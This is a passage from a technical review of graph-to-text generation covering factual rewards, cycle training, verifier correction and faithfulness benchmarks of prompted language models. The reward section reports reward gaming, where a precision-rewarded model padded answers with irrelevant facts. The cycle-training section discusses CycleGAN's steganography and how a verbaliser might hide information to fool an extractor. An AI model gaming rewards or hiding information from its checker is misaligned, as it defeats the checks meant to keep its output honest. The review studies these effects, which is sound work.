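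Researchers now also use factual rewards to train general language models, mostly to answer questions. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline, whereas self-critical training uses the reward of the greedily decoded text. Questions don't come with input triples to check the answers against, so the reward needs another source of correct facts.

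The reward most similar to the extraction reward is the one used for *Kongzi*, a model that answers questions about Chinese history (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A program extracts the entities and relations from an answer, and an embedding function turns the resulting graph into a vector. The reward is the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector of a correct graph, so both missing and added facts should lower it. But a single wrong relation may barely change the vector, and the similarity does not show which fact is wrong.

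The historical accuracy of the version with 7 billion parameters, as rated by GPT-4o, rose from 51.0 to 58.5 after reinforcement learning. Besides rewarding graph similarity, the training rewarded coherence and correct format and penalised repetition, so the effect of graph similarity alone is unknown.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, describe KLCF, a method that rewards precision and recall separately. They collect facts from the untrained model's answers, check them against Wikipedia, and keep the supported ones as a checklist for each question. One reward measures how much of the checklist the new answer covers and whether it contradicts any item. The other uses a small model's estimate of the probability that each claim in the answer is true. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model on LongWiki, a set of questions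 that call for long answers.

| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 |

Like a count of correct triples, the checklist reward does not penalize false claims about anything not on its list. Used alone, it slightly lowered precision. The truthfulness reward alone cut recall almost in half on LongWiki, but recall stayed slightly above the untrained model's on two other benchmarks. Combining the two rewards gave higher recall and precision than the untrained model's on all three benchmarks.

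Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that a model rewarded only for precision learns to write shorter, less detailed answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. Their comparison of rewards for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shows a different way of gaming the reward. "Preferred" is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to one from the untrained model.

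| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With precision as the only reward, answers contained more supported facts than before, but some included irrelevant material. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave one sentence about him and then many correct facts about immigration law. The answers may have stayed long because the researchers computed precision by dividing the number of supported facts by the total number of facts plus one. A single correct fact therefore scores only 0.5, while nine score 0.9. Adding one to the denominator would also keep a precision reward for triples from scoring the shortest correct text as high as the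 complete one.

In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) argues against measuring precision alone, using data closer to RDF. Models explained decisions in Formula 1 races from timing data, and a program listed every fact that a good explanation should include. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six models (0.89) but covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last on F1. But in English, the same model covered 84% and came first on F1. Santillana evaluated finished texts and did not train models with these scores, but a reward based on precision alone would also leave omissions unpunished.

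These warnings concern rewards that neglect recall, whereas the reward of Gao and colleagues neglects precision. Balancing the two is also easier in RDF-to-text generation, because the input is already a complete list of what the text should contain, and anything else is an addition. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, needed web searches to check claims, and Li and colleagues needed a checklist that can leave out relevant facts.

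### Which rewards have been tried on this task

| Reward | What the program compares the text with | Tested on RDF-to-text |
|---|---|---|
| Count of correct triples (Gao and colleagues) | input triples | yes, WebNLG 2017 and DART |
| PARENT (Rebuffel and colleagues) | reference text and data | yes, seen categories of WebNLG |
| METEOR and similar scores (Dognin and colleagues) | reference text | yes, WebNLG 2020 and TEKGEN |
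| Graph similarity (Yang and colleagues) | correct graph for the answer | no, questions on Chinese history |
| Checklist and truthfulness (Li and colleagues) | checked facts and a truthfulness model | no, long answers to questions |
| Precision, detail and relevance (Chen and colleagues) | search results and another model's answer | no, long answers to questions |

No one appears to have published an RDF-to-text experiment that uses F1 over extracted triples as the reward, or that applies any extraction reward to a current language model. Recent work has instead taken up the reverse task of building graphs from text. One of *ReGen*'s successors in this task, *AutoGraph-R1* (2025), trains a model to build knowledge graphs and rewards those that help a second system answer questions.

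Fine-tuned verbalisers with long inputs have the most room for improvement. In the tests by Priyanka and colleagues, one automatic judge flagged unsupported or contradictory statements in 4.6% of T5-large's texts about a single triple and in 30.9% of those about five. For Gemma-4-31B, a prompted model, the figures were 2.0% and 5.3%. These figures exclude omissions, which the judge assessed separately. A reward that counts correct triples would penalise an unsupported or contradictory statement only if it replaced a correct one.

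## Cycle training and correction by a verifier

Extraction can also reduce errors without supplying a reward. In cycle training, a verbaliser and an extractor produce training examples for each other, so developers need few or no pairs of triples and text. Developers can also leave the verbaliser unchanged and use a verifier, a model that compares a text with its triples, to correct the text during or after generation.

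### Two models that train each other

Guo, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *CycleGT*, start with a collection of texts and a separate collection of triple sets, with no record of which belong together. Training alternates between two cycles:

1. In the text cycle, the extractor turns a human-written text t into triples, and the verbaliser learns to restore t from them.
2. In the graph cycle, the verbaliser turns a triple set g into text, and the extractor learns to restore g from it.

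If V is the verbaliser, with weights θ, and X the extractor, with weights φ, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(t \mid X(t))\bigr], \qquad L_{\text{graph}}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\bigl[-\log p_\varphi(g \mid V(g))\bigr]$$

where E is the average over the collection. Both are ordinary cross-entropy losses, except that a model has produced the input. The target is always a real text or a real triple set.

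Each loss trains only the second model in its cycle. The gradient of the graph loss cannot pass back through the generated text to the verbaliser, because discrete tokens do not change smoothly with θ. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the text as a fixed input and update only the extractor.

The graph cycle therefore does not directly correct a verbaliser that omits facts. If the verbaliser leaves out Alan Shepard's time in space, the extractor can't restore that triple and the loss rises. Training then updates the extractor to return the triple even though the text does not express it. The verbaliser learns only from the text cycle, where the quality of its inputs depends on the extractor that produced them.

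### Consistent but wrong

The two models can therefore come to share an error. If the extractor has learned to add the time in space whenever a text mentions Shepard's birthplace, it will do so for human-written texts too. In the text cycle, the verbaliser is then given both triples and trained to produce a sentence that expresses only the birthplace, so it learns to omit the time in space.

The models could even satisfy both losses perfectly while getting facts wrong. Suppose the verbaliser writes "died in" for birthPlace and "was born in" for deathPlace, and the extractor makes the same swap. The triple (Alan Shepard, birthPlace, New Hampshire) becomes "Alan Shepard died in New Hampshire", from which the extractor recovers the original triple. The text cycle also recovers its original sentence, so neither loss favours the correct assignment. Pre-training probably does, since "birth" and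 "born" often appear in similar contexts in T5's pre-training text. Training on a few correct pairs would also rule out the swap.

CycleGAN, the image model that made cycle training popular, learns to convert one kind of image into another and back. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) shows that it hides information about the source image in a faint, high-frequency signal. In an example retold in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it converted aerial photos into maps that looked normal but contained enough hidden detail to restore the photos.

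A verbaliser could similarly hide information about an omitted fact in its choice of words, for instance by writing "a native of New Hampshire" only when it omits the time in space. But CycleGAN's loss can train the first network to hide information because pixels have continuous values, which let the loss reach that network through the image. The losses of Guo and colleagues have no such path. The risk would be greater if developers used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser whenever the extractor restored the triples.

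One safeguard is a check that stays fixed during training, so it can't adapt to the generator's mistakes. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) uses cycle consistency for a related task, explaining formal certificates in ordinary language. A symbolic check enforces faithfulness, and a language model judges only fluency. A learned model that reads the explanation might still adapt to the generator's mistakes.

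Cycle training also assumes a one-to-one correspondence between texts and triple sets, but a triple set has many correct verbalisations. "Was born in" and "a native of" lead to the same triple, which doesn't indicate which wording the verbaliser should restore, so the text loss stays above zero even if both models are perfect. *Fork or Fail* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a conditional variational autoencoder, which gives the verbaliser an extra variable that can represent the differences between texts with the same triples. This also lets the verbaliser produce more varied texts.

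### Training without pairs

*CycleGT* uses T5-base as the verbaliser. Its extractor is a recurrent network that predicts the relation between each pair of entities. The entities come from the dataset's annotations or from a separate program, so the extractor cannot drop or invent entities itself. This rules out some errors it could otherwise share with the verbaliser.

For WebNLG 2017, Guo and colleagues separately shuffled the texts and triple sets of 13,036 training pairs. Their verbaliser reached 55.5 BLEU, compared with 56.4 for the same T5-base trained on the original pairs and 37.7 for the best earlier method without pairs. The extractor also came close to its supervised version, with an F1 of 58.4% against 60.6%. On WebNLG 2020, however, the verbaliser scored 44.6 BLEU, more than nine points below the best supervised entry.

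Shuffled WebNLG is an easy test because every text still has its exact counterpart among the triple sets. GenWiki is more realistic, with 1.3 million texts and graphs that share topics but do not match one to one. On GenWiki, cycle training reached 41.3 BLEU, compared with 35.0 for a model trained on automatically matched pairs. Both used the same graph-based verbaliser instead of T5. The text cycle takes its triples from the sentence itself, which could reduce the additions and omissions that mismatched pairs cause, but Guo and colleagues did not count these errors.

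### Adding 100 pairs

In *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*, Wang, Collins and colleagues (2023) used T5-base for both models, so they did not need a separate program to find entities. They compared cycle training from the start with cycle training after fine-tuning on 100 pairs. They used WebNLG and three parts of DART: the E2E restaurant data and two sets based on Wikipedia tables, WTQ and WSQL. The table gives BLEU, averaged over five runs.

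| Training | WebNLG | E2E | WTQ | WSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 42.8 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 23.0 |
| 100 pairs | 33.6 | 25.3 | 15.3 | 23.3 |
| Cycle training, no pairs | 36.4 | 27.9 | 20.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 pairs, then cycle training | 41.8 | 29.2 | 20.9 | 25.6 |
| *Pairs in the full training set* | *35,426* | *33,482* | *3,253* | *526* |

With 100 pairs, cycle training came within about one point of full supervision on the first three datasets. Training on more text from the same source does not fully explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues instead pre-trained T5 on those texts with a denoising objective and then fine-tuned it on the 100 pairs, it scored only 33.4 on WebNLG.

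Cycle training without pairs failed on WSQL, probably because 526 texts are too few for two untrained models to correct each other's early mistakes. Wang and colleagues instead point to the dataset's small vocabulary and small number of relations. That seems less likely, since E2E has far fewer relations (41 against 946) and caused no such failure. WSQL's test set has only 38 examples, so the apparent lead over full supervision in the last row is weak evidence of a real advantage.

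Two experts also marked errors in 204 generated texts. The table shows errors per 100 input triples for all four datasets combined. "Contradictions" are mostly distortions and relation errors.

| Training | Contradictions | Additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs | 8.1 | 14.8 | 21.4 |
| 100 pairs, then cycle training | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| All pairs | 2.1 | 11.5 | 8.5 |

Cycle training removed more than four fifths of the additions and omissions that remained after fine-tuning on 100 pairs alone. One input includes the facts that the photographer Liselotte Grschebina was born in Karlsruhe, that Karlsruhe is in Germany, and that she was an Israeli national. The model trained only on 100 pairs wrote "Karlsruhe, Israel" and omitted three facts. After cycle training, it named the right country and omitted only the nationality, as did the fully supervised model.

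In the table, cycle training even does better than full supervision. On WebNLG, its omission rate was 1.8, against 10.3 for full supervision, and its addition rate was 1.5 against 6.7. But the 204 texts include only 17 for each method and dataset, so a few texts could account for the difference. The improvement over training on 100 pairs alone is larger and agrees with the BLEU scores.

Wang and colleagues also tested how closely the collection of triple sets and the collection of texts must match. They took half of WebNLG's triple sets and varied the share of texts that described them, keeping the number of texts constant and using no paired examples. BLEU was 26.7 when no texts matched, 35.8 when half did and 37.4 when all did. The two collections therefore need to cover many of the same facts, but going from half to complete overlap improves BLEU only slightly.

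Cycle training thus came close to supervised training when the collections were large and overlapped substantially, and when 100 pairs or reliable entity annotations gave the models a good start. Wang and colleagues warn that each model is trained on the other's output as if it were correct, which is most misleading early in training.

### When the extractor fails

In *Improving Graph-to-Text Generation Using Cycle Training* (2023), Polat, Tiddi and colleagues had all of WebNLG's pairs and used cycle training to reduce additions. They compared CycleGT with a fine-tuned T5-small, training each for five epochs on a laptop. One annotator checked 100 test examples.

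| Texts with at least one | T5-small | CycleGT |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the input cannot confirm | 41% | 28% |
| Contradiction or nonsensical statement | 31% | 44% |
| Error of either kind | 52% | 62% |

Cycle training appears to have reduced additions but increased other errors by the same amount. The paper's text reports a larger drop in additions, from 41% for T5 to 18% for CycleGT, but only the T5 figure includes texts that also contained other errors. The annotator did not count omissions.

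Neither change is good evidence about cycle training. The extractor returned no triples for 68% of the test texts and had an F1 score of 0.14, so it could provide little useful training. CycleGT's verbaliser also had T5's architecture but not its pre-trained weights, whereas the baseline had both. A model without pre-training has learned fewer names that it could add, which alone might explain the drop in additions. Both systems were also weak, scoring about 20 BLEU.

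### Listing the errors and revising the text

A verifier can correct a text without changing the verbaliser. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained XQDT to label each input triple as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to write out any extra facts in the text as new triples. They made the training examples from WebNLG and E2E by changing the data and, in some cases, the text. For example, removing a triple from the input turns the corresponding statement in the text into an extra fact.

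On artificial errors made from WebNLG, the version used for correction had an F1 score of about 97% for omitted and incorrect triples but only 79% for extra facts. Extra facts are harder because the model has to formulate them itself, whereas it can copy omitted and incorrect triples from the input. On real errors in the machine-written KELM corpus, the model had a precision of 69% and a recall of 74%.

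Correction then works in rounds:

1. XQDT compares the text with the triples and lists the errors.
2. A general language model receives the triples, the text and the list, with instructions to treat the triples as the only authority and change as little as possible.
3. XQDT checks the revised text, and the process repeats for up to three rounds.

In one example, the input listed rock as the genre of the live album *Bootleg Series Volume 1: The Quine Tapes* and *Squeeze* as the album before it. The generated text omitted the genre and reversed the order of the albums. XQDT first reported only the missing genre, and the language model added it. In the second round, XQDT detected the reversed order, and the language model corrected it.

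Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared XQDT with feedback from FactSpotter and from an entailment model. They also tested Self-Refine, in which the language model generates feedback on its own output, and PiVe, an earlier verifier that checks an extractor's output for missing triples. The table shows WebNLG scores after one and three rounds of revision by a small and a large version of Llama 3. The F1 columns show results for the reverse task, in which the system corrects extracted triples instead of text.

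| Feedback | Triples, F1 (8B) | Triples, F1 (70B) | Text, BLEU (8B) | Text, BLEU (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.5 | 67.5 | 53.81 | 53.81 |
| XQDT | 69.6 → 70.7 | 72.7 → 73.1 | 53.93 → 53.88 | 53.97 → 53.98 |
| FactSpotter | 67.4 → 67.0 | 69.0 → 68.9 | 53.52 → 53.45 | 53.63 → 53.58 |
| Entailment | 66.1 → 65.8 | 69.3 → 69.3 | 53.05 → 53.08 | 53.21 → 53.10 |
| PiVe | 67.5 → 67.3 | 67.5 → 67.5 | not tested | not tested |
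| Self-Refine | 62.0 → 57.9 | 66.6 → 64.7 | 48.51 → 47.26 | 54.17 → 54.21 |

XQDT clearly improved the extracted triples, by up to ten points on GenWiki, although entailment did better there with one of the larger revision models. The differences for generated text were tiny. With the small Llama, XQDT did best and Self-Refine made the text worse, but with the large Llama, Self-Refine had the highest BLEU score.

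Later rounds improved extraction slightly, with most of the gain coming in the second round. In text generation, the third round changed XQDT's BLEU score by no more than 0.05. A further round can correct an individual text, as with the bootleg album, but such corrections were too rare or too small to affect the average.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues say the gains were small because the original generator was already strong and because a reported error translates directly into an edit to a list of triples, but not into an edit to a sentence. BLEU may also miss corrections of a word or two. The study does not count factual errors before and after correction, so it is unclear how many the loop removed from the texts.

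### A critic during decoding

Correction can also take place while the text is being written. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, trained a classifier, the critic, to judge whether an unfinished text still agrees with the triples. At each step, the system scores a candidate token as

$$\log P(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, S) + \lambda \log P(c \mid y_{1:i}, S)$$

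where S is the set of triples, c means that the text so far matches them, and λ is 0.25 on WebNLG. The weight rises gradually over the first five tokens, because the critic is unreliable on very short openings. To save time, it judges only the five most probable tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "Alan Shepard spent 130170", and the verbaliser gives "hours" a probability of 0.5 and "minutes" 0.4. If the critic gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the combined scores are 0.28 for "hours" and 0.39 for "minutes", so "minutes" is chosen. If the verbaliser's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3 instead, "hours" would still be chosen with the same critic probabilities. The method therefore corrects only errors about which the verbaliser is uncertain.

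When FactSpotter guides decoding, it favours tokens that express missing triples. The critic penalises tokens that don't fit the input, but an incomplete text can still get a perfect score. The critic should therefore mainly reduce additions, distortions and relation errors.

Lango and Dušek applied the critic to a BART model and had five experts check the output for 100 WebNLG inputs. The table includes three of the five critics, which differ in how the researchers created the incorrect training examples.

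| Incorrect examples | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Random wrong token | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| Random sentences and tokens | 29% | 21% | 27% |
| Tokens proposed by the verbaliser | 37% | 22% | 26% |

The first critic reduced major hallucinations by ten percentage points overall and by 20 points for inputs of five or more triples. It hardly affected misspelt names. With only 100 inputs, the overall reduction could be partly due to chance, but an automatic entailment measure also improved. That improvement was statistically significant for the critic trained with random sentences.

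The critics trained on the verbaliser's own output helped least, possibly because many of the supposed mistakes in that output are correct. For a ship 125.8 metres long, the opening "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m" counted as an incorrect example because the reference text mentions the engine first. A critic trained on such cases learns to penalise text that gives the facts in a different order.

### The cost of checking every text

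Cycle training requires extra computation only during training, and the finished verbaliser runs at its normal speed. Wang and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs, which on WebNLG means generating at most a few million texts and triple sets with a model of 220 million parameters.

Run-time checks add computation for every text. For a text of 22 tokens, the critic must evaluate 110 candidates. XQDT's verifier has 8 billion parameters and must check even a faultless text once, while a faulty one may need three checks and three revisions. Checking each sentence once in a corpus the size of KELM, which has 18 million sentences, would probably take far more computation than cycle training. The extra computation may be acceptable for a service that generates a few thousand texts a day.

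None of these studies compares cycle training and run-time correction on the same verbaliser. Cycle training has the larger measured reduction in errors, but it started from a model trained on only 100 pairs, which left more errors to remove. It also requires access to the model's weights. The critic needs the model's token probabilities. XQDT needs only the triples and the text, so it works even with a commercial model that developers cannot retrain.

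XQDT can also report errors that remain after the last revision, so that an editor can check the text or a template can replace it. But at its precision on KELM, about three in ten reported errors would be false alarms.

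## Errors of prompted large language models

Prompted language models omit fewer triples than fine-tuned verbalisers and rarely garble a name or reverse a relation, but they still add plausible details missing from the input. Automatic judges miss most of these additions, so comparisons that rely on these judges can overstate the faithfulness of prompted models.

### The October 2026 benchmark

In October 2026, Priyanka and colleagues compared four prompted models (GPT-5 mini, Gemma-4-31B, Granite-4.2-30B and the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra) with two fine-tuned ones, T5-large and T5-Gemma2, a newer and larger encoder-decoder. They trained T5-Gemma2 with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Each prompt contained three worked examples, because scores in a preliminary test rose with up to three examples and fell with more.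 The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to a minimum.

The test data came from WebNLG 2017 (1,862 graphs), WebNLG 2020 and DART. Two other language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, judged each text against its triples. They answered three yes-or-no questions about faithfulness: whether the input supports every fact, whether all names and values are right, and whether all relations are right. For each triple, they also judged whether the text describes it. The table shows results for WebNLG 2017, and its last two columns use DeepSeek's answers.

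| Model | Unfaithful (DeepSeek) | Unfaithful (GLM) | Unfaithful, 1–2 → 4–7 triples | With an omission, 1–2 → 4–7 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 17.5% | 12.1% | 8% → 26% | 3% → 27% |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 23.2% | 16.4% | 9% → 38% | 3% → 27% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 9.7% | 5.3% | 6% → 13% | 1% → 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.2% | 3.4% | 4% → 12% | 1% → 4% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 8.5% | 3.5% | 5% → 12% | 1% → 6% |
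| Gemma-4-31B | 4.5% | 2.4% | 3% → 5% | 1% → 5% |

The judges found 12% to 23% of the fine-tuned models' texts unfaithful, compared with 2% to 10% of the prompted models' texts. Both judges also preferred all four prompted models on WebNLG 2020 and DART. T5-large, however, had the highest BLEU score on WebNLG 2017 and DART.

The fine-tuned models' failures were also more serious. According to DeepSeek, 146 of T5-large's texts and 198 of T5-Gemma2's failed all three questions, compared with 20 to 46 for each prompted model. As input size increased, failure rates rose by many more percentage points for the fine-tuned models, but GPT-5 mini's rate roughly tripled from a lower starting point, about the same relative increase as T5-large's.

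The benchmark does not prove that fine-tuning causes the errors, because it includes no model in both fine-tuned and prompted form. T5-large's size and age may also contribute, since it has less than a billion parameters and is years older than the prompted models. T5-Gemma2 is newer and larger but did even worse, which suggests that size and age are not the whole explanation. However, it was fine-tuned with LoRA, which may suit this task less well than full fine-tuning.

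### What the judges missed

Priyanka and colleagues then checked the judges' verdicts by hand. One researcher annotated the texts that T5-large and Nemotron generated for the same 110 WebNLG graphs. A second reviewed the texts that the first had marked as failures and those that the first had passed but a judge had flagged.

| Out of 110 texts | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, by hand | 14 | 9 |
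| With a contradiction or a garbled name or value | 10 | 0 |
| With an unsupported elaboration | 3 | 9 |
| With an omitted triple | 11 | 1 |
| Flagged as unfaithful by DeepSeek (correctly) | 21 (11) | 6 (1) |
| Flagged as unfaithful by GLM (correctly) | 14 (11) | 2 (0) |

The counts by kind for T5-large add up to 13 instead of 14, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The judges were good at finding omissions. T5-large left out a triple in 11 texts, of which DeepSeek found 10 and GLM found 9, and they named the same missing triples as the annotator. DeepSeek detected all 10 of T5-large's contradictions and garbled names, and GLM detected 8. But the judges flagged only 1 of the 12 unsupported elaborations that the two models together produced.

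The judges' percentages are therefore close to meaningless as error rates for Nemotron. In the sample, DeepSeek flagged 5% of Nemotron's texts and the annotators found 8% unfaithful, but only one text was on both lists. DeepSeek undercounted Nemotron's unfaithful texts and overcounted T5-large's, flagging 21 when 14 were unfaithful. As a result, T5-large was unfaithful 3.5 times as often as Nemotron by DeepSeek's count, but about 1.6 times as often by the annotators' count. The difference between the annotators' counts, 14 for T5-large and 9 for Nemotron, is not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

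On the benchmark, Nemotron omitted triples in fewer texts than T5-large (1 against 11) and made fewer contradictions and distortions (0 against 10). In a sign test, which uses only the graphs where the two models differ, chance alone would produce each of these differences less than 1% of the time. Finding no contradictions or distortions in 110 texts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. It is less certain that Nemotron makes more additions than T5-large, since the difference is small (9 against 3).

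Gemma had low rates, but it is unknown how many additions it made, because Nemotron was the only prompted model in the hand-checked sample. The second researcher also saw the judges' explanations, which may have influenced the final labels. Nobody counted errors that both the annotator and the judges missed.

Language models are lenient judges in other evaluations too. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) gave crowdworkers and four language models the same instructions for rating texts from 1 to 7. On new data from Wikidata, the best system's average score for avoiding additions was 5.81 from the crowdworkers and 6.86 from the models. Both groups ranked the systems similarly, so the leniency matters most when someone reads a model's score as an absolute measure of accuracy.

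### Input that contradicts what a model knows

A model could also depart from a triple that contradicts what it learned in pre-training. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) had ChatGPT describe factual, counterfactual and fictional triples, and found a significant connection between the model's prior knowledge and the quality of its text.

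The GEM task used the same three kinds of input. For example, Barack Obama might be born in 1961 in a factual triple, Lady Gaga in 1961 in its counterfactual version, and an invented person in 4397 in its fictional version. Jobanputra and Demberg (2025) report the crowdworkers' ratings for their own system in *Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task*. The system prompted Mixtral 8x7B and had the highest average on every criterion.

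| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions, DBpedia data | 5.61 | 5.14 | 5.76 |
| No additions, Wikidata data | 6.15 | 5.53 | 5.76 |
| Grammar, DBpedia data | 6.07 | 5.83 | 5.98 |
| Grammar, Wikidata data | 6.28 | 6.08 | 6.01 |

The rating for additions fell by about half a point when the input was counterfactual. But the rating for grammar also fell, by about 0.2, although a false triple is no harder to put into grammatical English than a true one of the same form. Swapping entities can produce odd combinations that are hard to phrase, and some raters may have marked texts down for being absurd.

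When Lango and Dušek switched names in the input, Llama 3.3's rate of additions rose from 3% to 21%. A rule-based program with no knowledge of the world provides a control. Its rate, assessed by the same automatic judge, rose from 3.4% to 6.9%. The program cannot have remembered the true facts, so an increase of that size can come from the odd inputs or the judge. Llama's increase was about five times as large and probably reflects a conflict between the input and memorized facts.

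In a much larger study, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (September 2026) found almost no such effect. They took questions that native speakers had written about Czech and Slovak local matters and turned the questions and answers into triples. They then made counterfactual versions by swapping in other entities of the same type, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. This gave 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples. Nine open-weight models with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters described every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another language model, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of the 102,492 texts from 1 to 5.

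| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

The counterfactual texts scored only 0.049 points lower than the factual ones, and bias in the judge, Kimi, may explain even that difference. On 648 texts, Kimi's scores exceeded the researchers' own ratings by 0.35 points for factual inputs and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This bias of 0.19 points in favour of factual texts is about four times the difference Kimi measured. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the difference was 0.177 points, which would have looked like clear evidence of a conflict. But DeepSeek agreed much less with the human ratings. On 108 texts not used to tune the judges' instructions, its agreement was 0.35, compared with 0.71 for Kimi, where 1 is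 perfect.

One reason not to conclude that the conflict has disappeared is that the models often did not know the facts. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time and the small models did barely better than chance. If a model has no knowledge of an event, a false triple about it does not conflict with anything the model has learned. To allow for this, the researchers grouped the inputs by each model's own classification. The large models then scored 4.94 on inputs they classified as factual and 4.92 on those they classified as counterfactual, while the medium models scored slightly higher on the inputs they classified as counterfactual.

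The other reason is that an average can hide rare but serious errors. If one text in 80 dropped from 5 points to 1, the average would fall by only 0.05. The study includes such cases. One triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, with no sign to the reader that it had replaced a value from the database. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born.

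The output language affected faithfulness far more than whether the input was true. Average faithfulness was 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, where the small models scored 1.43 and the large ones 4.85. Most of this drop comes from texts that were in the wrong language or copied the triples, rather than from factual errors. Kimi put about 36% of the Upper Sorbian texts in these categories and was instructed to give them the lowest score.

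### Instructions and worked examples

Kochelka and colleagues also tried to fix this by telling the models that some inputs deliberately contradict common knowledge, and that they should treat every triple as authoritative and not correct it. The average score fell by 0.012, and nearly half of the texts did not change. Llama 4 Scout, the model that had corrected the date of the battle, scored 0.188 lower with the new instruction, although the researchers attribute the largest changes to formatting in Upper Sorbian.

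The instruction may have failed because the original prompt already told the models to use only the information in the triples and to preserve all numbers and dates exactly. A similar instruction worked where the original prompt was vaguer. In *OMNIA*, Ieng, Sahri and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn 500 candidate triples, many of them false, into sentences. The model got 8% of them wrong with a simple prompt, and none wrong when the prompt told it to express each triple as it stood, valid or not. Lango and Dušek's prompt for Llama 3.3 asked only for a plain text description of the data, which may be one reason switched names caused so many additions in their experiment.

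The same omission may have affected the October benchmark. Its prompt forbids explanations and commentary but does not forbid adding facts, so Nemotron's nine elaborations show what the model does by default. A stricter prompt might have prevented some of them. The prompt also states that relations "are undirected", which is wrong for RDF. This could have encouraged reversed relations, although the annotators found none in Nemotron's texts.

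Priyanka and colleagues had written this prompt to fix other problems. When they only asked GPT-5 mini to generate text from the graph, it sometimes treated the subject, relation and object markers as names. In one case, it split the name of the asteroid "66063 1998 RO1" and added several sentences about how ambiguous the data was. The longer prompt removed these errors.

*On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation Using Large Language Models* (by Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov) compares several successive versions of a prompt. Given the simplest, which asked for a translation from graph to text, Llama-3-8B added the phrase "a professional aviator" to its description of the Chinese astronaut Nie Haisheng, identified in the triples as a fighter pilot. The phrase disappeared with the second version, which told the model to mention only items from the graph. The last version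 added worked examples and had the model go through the triples one by one, checking that its description used all the words of each.

The researchers measured the result on WebNLG 2020 with AlignScore, a model trained to estimate whether one text supports another. GPT-4o rose from 0.89 with a simple prompt to 0.95 with the last version, and Gemma-2-9b from 0.91 to 0.95, while Llama-3-8B hardly changed (0.896 to 0.902). The last version differs from the simple one in several ways, so the gains cannot be attributed specifically to the ban on outside information, the examples or the step-by-step check. AlignScore normally tests only whether the source supports the text, so it would not detect omissions, and nobody checked the texts by hand.

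For comparison, the paper gives an AlignScore of 0.15 for P², the fine-tuned system that came first in the 2020 challenge. This low score seems more likely to come from a mistake in computing it than from P² being almost always unfaithful. P²'s texts were closer to the references than those of any prompted model, and its examples in the paper contain one error each. In a text about the film *English Without Tears*, P² named the composer as the writer but got most of the other facts right.

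One of GPT-4o's better-scoring texts avoids errors by being vague. The triples name Polydor Records and Universal Music Group as the labels of an album, and GPT-4o wrote that the album "is associated with" both. No triple contradicts this, but the reader does not learn that the two companies are the album's labels.

The choice of examples may also matter. Jobanputra and Demberg selected training examples that shared as many relations as possible with the input and had a similar number of triples, so the model could see how to phrase each relation. They credit this method for their first place in the GEM task. Their system averaged 5.66 for avoiding additions, slightly ahead of the runner-up's 5.60, and 5.89 for avoiding omissions, against 5.58. The human ratings do not include Mixtral with other examples, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the selection and how much to the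 model.

### Rules written by language models

Another way to use a language model is to have it write a program that does the verbalising. The program cannot add facts from memory, because it has none. Lango and Dušek built such a system in December 2025, with language models in five roles:

1. The test engineer invents sets of triples until at least three tests cover each relation in the knowledge graph.
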